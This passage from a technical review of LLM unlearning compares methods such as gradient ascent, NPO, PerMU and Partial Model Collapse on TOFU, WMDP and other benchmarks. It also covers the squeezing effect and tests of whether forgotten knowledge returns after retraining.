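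The averages are less clear. The table shows the probability Llama-2-7B assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for length. The TOFU columns show results for unlearning 5 per cent of the authors.

| Method | TOFU, original questions | TOFU, reworded | Harry Potter, original | Harry Potter, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never trained on the forget set | 14.6% | 12.3% | 19.4% | 19.6% |
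| Gradient ascent | 83.4% | 60.2% | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| NPO | 84.4% | 61.5% | 65.1% | 63.1% |
| PerMU | 39.2% | 30.1% | 56.4% | 56.6% |

Wang, Jing and colleagues conclude that existing methods erase only the exact wording. But gradient ascent and NPO left the correct answer more probable on the original questions than on the reworded ones, so the models had not forgotten the exact wording either. The learning rates may explain this, because Wang, Jing and colleagues adjusted them to give every method similar utility, and most methods then produced too little forgetting to show whether it carries over to other wordings. MAGE's results on RWKU are better evidence that forgetting can depend on the form of the question, since scores fell sharply on plain questions and hardly at all on fill-in-the-blank sentences.

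The ZsRE scores look worse. After gradient ascent, Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE-L score of 92 on questions that used another name for the subject, 84 on reversed questions and 99 on questions one reasoning step further. A model without the facts scored about 50 on each. However, the table has no scores for the original questions, so it doesn't show how much the model had forgotten. The model had also probably learned the answers to the third set directly in fine-tuning, since a model of this size is unlikely to score 99 by combining facts. In that case, those answers were separate facts from the ones it was meant to forget.

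Wang, Jing and colleagues suggest two reasons why knowledge survives. The first word of the correct answer still ranks highly in the model's middle layers, and the model still assigns some probability to reworded answers, up to 17.5 per cent on the forget questions. The 17.5 per cent may be weak evidence of surviving knowledge, because a model never trained on the same authors assigned their true answers a probability of 15.5 per cent on reworded questions, apparently by the same measure.

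Their remedy, PerMU, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name, so that the model can't tell whom the question is about. If $p$ is the model's normal prediction for the next word and $p'$ its prediction with the noise, training moves the model towards

$$p' - C\,p,$$

where $C$ is 0.1 in the main tests. The subtraction lowers whatever the model would normally have said, so it can reach wordings that are not in the forget set.

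PerMU removed much more knowledge than the other methods on TOFU, but it lowered the probability of correct answers about retained authors to 88.2 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent for gradient ascent. Its overall utility score was still the highest because it scored higher on real authors and world facts.

A further test on the smaller model, Phi, suggests that strong enough forgetting carries over to reworded questions. Raising $C$ from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the probability of the correct answer from 27.1 to 2.8 per cent on the original questions and from 22.8 to 2.7 per cent on the reworded ones. It also reduced utility from 50.1 to 39.7.

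### The squeezing effect

A reworded answer can be harder to remove than the answer to a reworded question. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU. The original model answers that Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After NPO, the model still gives away the fact, answering "She mainly writes in English." Yet the probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the new answer has a ROUGE-L score of only 0.20, both of which suggest successful forgetting.

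The cause has been called the squeezing effect. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so any probability the target answer loses must go to other answers. Most of it goes to those that were already likely, which are often rephrasings of the target.

The effect follows from the gradient. A model gives each option $v$ a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. One step of gradient ascent on a target $y$ changes the scores by

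$$\Delta z_y = -\eta(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v \ \text{ for every other } v,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The target's score falls, and every other score rises in proportion to that option's probability.

For example, suppose the model has only four possible answers to the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The table shows one very large step, with $\eta=4$.

| Answer | Before | After |
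| --- | --- | --- |
| English, as worded in the forget set | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| English, in other words | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Mandarin | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Any other language | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The target answer has lost over 60 per cent of its probability, but the chance that the model outputs "English" has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.84.

To check that this happens in real models, Li, Wang and colleagues collected a range of answers from the original model and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the likeliest alternatives more probable. Gradient ascent later broke the model and lowered all the probabilities, while under NPO the alternatives stayed probable. Another language model also rated NPO's answers as closer in meaning to the originals than the answers of a model retrained without the target authors. The comparison with the retrained model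 matters because a model could easily guess "English" without any information about the author.

### Unlearning the model's own confident answers

Li, Wang and colleagues address this by suppressing the answers the model would otherwise give, which they call its beliefs. They have one method for single words and another for whole answers. Both have the model generate data during unlearning, whereas methods such as BiForget and CONFS generate it beforehand.

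The word-level version spreads the forgetting over several words. At each position, it takes the $k$ words the model currently finds most likely and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. A share $\lambda$ of the forgetting goes to these words and the rest to the target word. If $S$ is the combined probability of the top $k$ words before rescaling, the score of a likely alternative changes by

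$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{S}\right).$$

If the four answers in the example are treated as single words, with $k=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, then $S=0.9$ and the score of the reworded answer rises 44 per cent as much as it did under gradient ascent. It would fall only if $\lambda$ were greater than 0.9. In this simple case, the method usually slows the shift without reversing it. In Li, Wang and colleagues' measurements, however, the likely alternatives became steadily less probable, perhaps because each update changes weights that affect many words at once.

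The answer-level version samples complete answers to each forget question and adds them to the forget set. An engineer can sample once before training or repeatedly during it. Repeated sampling should work better against squeezing, since a rephrasing may become the model's most likely answer only after training has suppressed the original one. It could also help methods such as Reveal-and-Release, whose forget set stays fixed during unlearning.

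The added answers need to be ones the model is especially confident in. If they were a random sample from the model's current distribution $p$, their average gradient would be

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y) = \nabla\sum_y p(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. One step of gradient ascent on a large random sample would therefore change almost nothing. Sampling at a low temperature avoids this, as does continuing to train on answers from an earlier version of the model. The same applies to any self-generated forget set if the model unlearns random answers to the very prompts that produced them. MAGE and CONFS mostly avoid the problem by turning the answers into new questions.

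The table shows results on TOFU for Llama-3.1-8B. Every method includes a retain term. The score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, so higher is better.

| Method | 1% of authors | 5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Word level | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Answer level | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The answer-level version beat every other unlearning method that Li, Wang and colleagues tried on this model, but NPO was almost as good on the 10 per cent task. On the 1 per cent task, every method remained far from the retrained model.

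On WMDP, the answer-level version lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64 to 26 per cent on biosecurity and from 45 to 27 per cent on cybersecurity, while MMLU fell from 58 to 54 per cent. RMU did about as well, with 29 per cent on biosecurity, 27 per cent on cybersecurity and 55 per cent on MMLU. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would give the same information in its own words, so this test provides little evidence about squeezing.

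### Training on answers instead of against them

Another way to avoid pushing probability from one wording to another is to teach the model a different answer. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, do this using only answers that the model produces itself. Model collapse is the loss of variety in a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, causes it deliberately, but only for the questions the model should stop answering:

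1. Sample several answers to a forget question from the current model.
2. Pick the answer that has the least wording in common with the model's original answer.
3. Train the model to give that answer, and train it on the retain set at the same time.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

The choice in step 2 gives the training a direction. Without it, the average gradient would be zero, as it is when unlearning random samples, and the model would change only because of sampling noise.

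Repeatedly training a model on the best of several sampled answers can quickly make a rare answer dominant. Suppose the model gives its original answer 99 per cent of the time and says that there is no public information 1 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of ten samples is the rare answer is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6 per cent. If the rare answer is chosen whenever it appears, and training reproduces the chosen answers perfectly, the model will then give the rare answer 9.6 per cent of the time. This rises to 63 per cent after a second round and over 99.99 per cent after a third.

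Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each answer $x$ gets a reward $r(x)$ of at most $r^*$, and step 2 picks one of the samples with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)/\tau}$, so a smaller $\tau$ favours the best answer more strongly. The average of $e^{r(x)}$ then approaches $e^{r^*}$ and its variance approaches zero, so the model ends up giving only answers with the highest reward. The proof assumes that the original model gives such answers at least occasionally and that every round of training is error-free. In practice, the samples can miss these answers. With fewer than ten samples per question, Phi-1.5 settled on answers with lower rewards.

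The proof is about the reward, so it guarantees forgetting only if a high reward means that the knowledge is gone. The experiments defined the reward as 1 minus the ROUGE-L overlap with the original answer, so "She mainly writes in English" would score about 0.8 out of 1. The reward also favours any change from the original answer, so if that answer was wrong, the model could end up giving the right one.

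On TOFU, Partial Model Collapse achieved a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than six other methods, with 100 combinations of settings tried for each. But it trains on ROUGE-L, which gives it an advantage because the researchers also measured forgetting with ROUGE-L. The tests for leaks are more informative, although they use ROUGE-L too. When the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and kept the closest match to the truth, Partial Model Collapse leaked much less than most of the other methods. A model trained to say "I don't know" also seemed to have forgotten, but it revealed much of the information when the researchers made it begin its reply with "The answer is:". Partial Model Collapse leaked less in that test.

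Some of the new answers were refusals, but others were gibberish or made up, and Llama-3.2-3B often gave no answer. A person who asks a company to delete her details may not want the model to invent new ones. Scholten and colleagues suggest that a better reward could penalise this.

Partial Model Collapse suits data-blind unlearning because it needs questions but no correct answers. A company could take the questions from a CONFS forget set and discard the answers. The company would still depend on CONFS to generate questions that cover the knowledge to be removed.

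### Signs that a model has unlearned something

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues also found two side effects of NPO. The first is that it made words from the forget set less likely in unrelated text. If a model unlearns that John Doe is a carpenter, it should still be able to use the word "carpenter" elsewhere. They compared an NPO model with one that had never seen the forget set, using 100 Wikipedia passages. NPO lowered the probability of words that also occur in the forget set by 0.12 on average, and some words' probabilities fell from nearly 1 to 0. With Partial Model Collapse, the average change was about zero.

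The second side effect is that NPO can reveal the answers it was meant to hide. On 84 multiple-choice questions, the correct answer often became the least likely option, even though the researchers had reworded that answer. An attacker could therefore find it by choosing the least likely option, though this worked mainly on questions where one option had become extremely improbable. Partial Model Collapse did not show this pattern.

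This seems to conflict with the squeezing effect, in which NPO makes reworded correct answers more likely. Both experiments used TOFU's 10 per cent task, but with different models and settings. The strength of the training may explain the difference, since Li, Wang and colleagues found that gradient ascent first raised the probability of rephrasings and then lowered it. NPO could leave the model able to state some facts in other words, while suppressing others so strongly that their low probability stands out. Such strong suppression would pass a test that only checks whether the correct answer has become improbable.

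### The same forget set with different methods

Jha and colleagues built forget sets for songs and books, either by keyword search or from the exact test passages. The results with these sets also depended considerably on the unlearning method. They counted a passage as reproducible if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100.

Three methods used the same sets: SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO; UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions; and RMU. The table shows averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

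| Forget set and method | Fall in reproducible passages, requested works | Fall, other works | Change in general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search, SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| Keyword search, UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| Keyword search, RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |
| Exact passages, SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
| Exact passages, UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |
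| Exact passages, RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |

With SimNPO, the forget set found by keyword search looks almost useless and the exact passages look far better, but with UNDIAL the two sets remove nearly the same amount. Jha and colleagues did not test generated forget sets, but comparisons between those could easily depend on the unlearning method too. That is a good reason not to rank the writers of biosecurity textbooks from Zhu and colleagues' comparison, which used only one method.

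None of the combinations was selective. Jha and colleagues suspect that different works depend on some of the same text. The Weeknd's song "Red Terror", for example, quotes a poem from 1910.

Their results also show that a model can forget the wording of a text but still know its content. After unlearning the exact passages with UNDIAL, the models could no longer reproduce any of the requested passages or most of the others, yet their accuracy on questions about the content of the songs and books fell by only 2.6 percentage points. This is the right outcome for a copyright request, but it would be a failure if the text were someone's medical history.

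### Retraining the model to see what returns

All these tests examine the unlearned model's outputs. A stricter test is to train the model a little more and check whether the knowledge returns. If it returns even though the new training data doesn't contain it, unlearning must have hidden the knowledge without deleting it.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, ran this test on several models and methods. In one experiment, they gave Yi-6B 100 requests, one after another, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They then fine-tuned the model once on all the data from those requests. The table shows accuracy, presumably at predicting the next token.

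| Method and learning rate | Forget texts: unlearned | Forget texts: retrained | Retained texts: unlearned | Retained texts: retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

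Gradient ascent appeared to destroy the model at the two lower learning rates, but one pass of training repaired it. At the highest rate, the damage was permanent and affected everything. Neither result meets the goal of a deletion request, which is to remove the target permanently and leave the rest intact.

The recovery on the forget texts is weak evidence by itself, because retraining on those texts could have taught them again. The recovery on the retained texts is more convincing, because those texts weren't in the retraining data. Xu, Yue and colleagues also report that retraining on 10 per cent of the forget set was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. Retraining on retained or unrelated text also restored it, but more slowly.

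Changes in the model's activations gave some indication of which damage would last. The researchers measured how far the average activations in each layer had moved along two main directions. After gradient ascent, the average distance was about 10 to 12 at the two lower learning rates and 133 at the highest. Accuracy was much less informative because it had collapsed at all three rates.

Xu, Yue and colleagues came closer to lasting, targeted forgetting in one case, when they combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget texts fell to 27.8 per cent and recovered only to 31.5 per cent after retraining on unrelated data. But accuracy on the retained texts also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent, and the retraining included none of the forget texts. They therefore call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible". A model that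 had never seen these texts would probably score well above 31.5 per cent, because much of any abstract or program is predictable.

Reveal-and-Release, which uses self-generated forget data, has a repair step that in effect tested whether knowledge remained after unlearning, although the step had a different purpose. Training on other types of entity restored more than half of the model's original score for finding people's names, so the model must have kept much of that skill. Toxicity and coding ability also partly returned after repair.

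The results described earlier for the generated textbooks, BiForget, MAGE and CONFS come from models that had no further training after unlearning, so they don't show whether the knowledge was deleted or only hidden. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues leave retraining tests of Partial Model Collapse to future work.

TOFU could be used to test CONFS fairly. An experimenter could unlearn the target authors with a CONFS forget set, retrain the model on half of the facts in that set, and test it on the other half. A control model that had never learned about those authors would get the same retraining and test, to show how many answers could be guessed. If the unlearned model did much better than the control on the untrained half, unlearning had not removed those facts.
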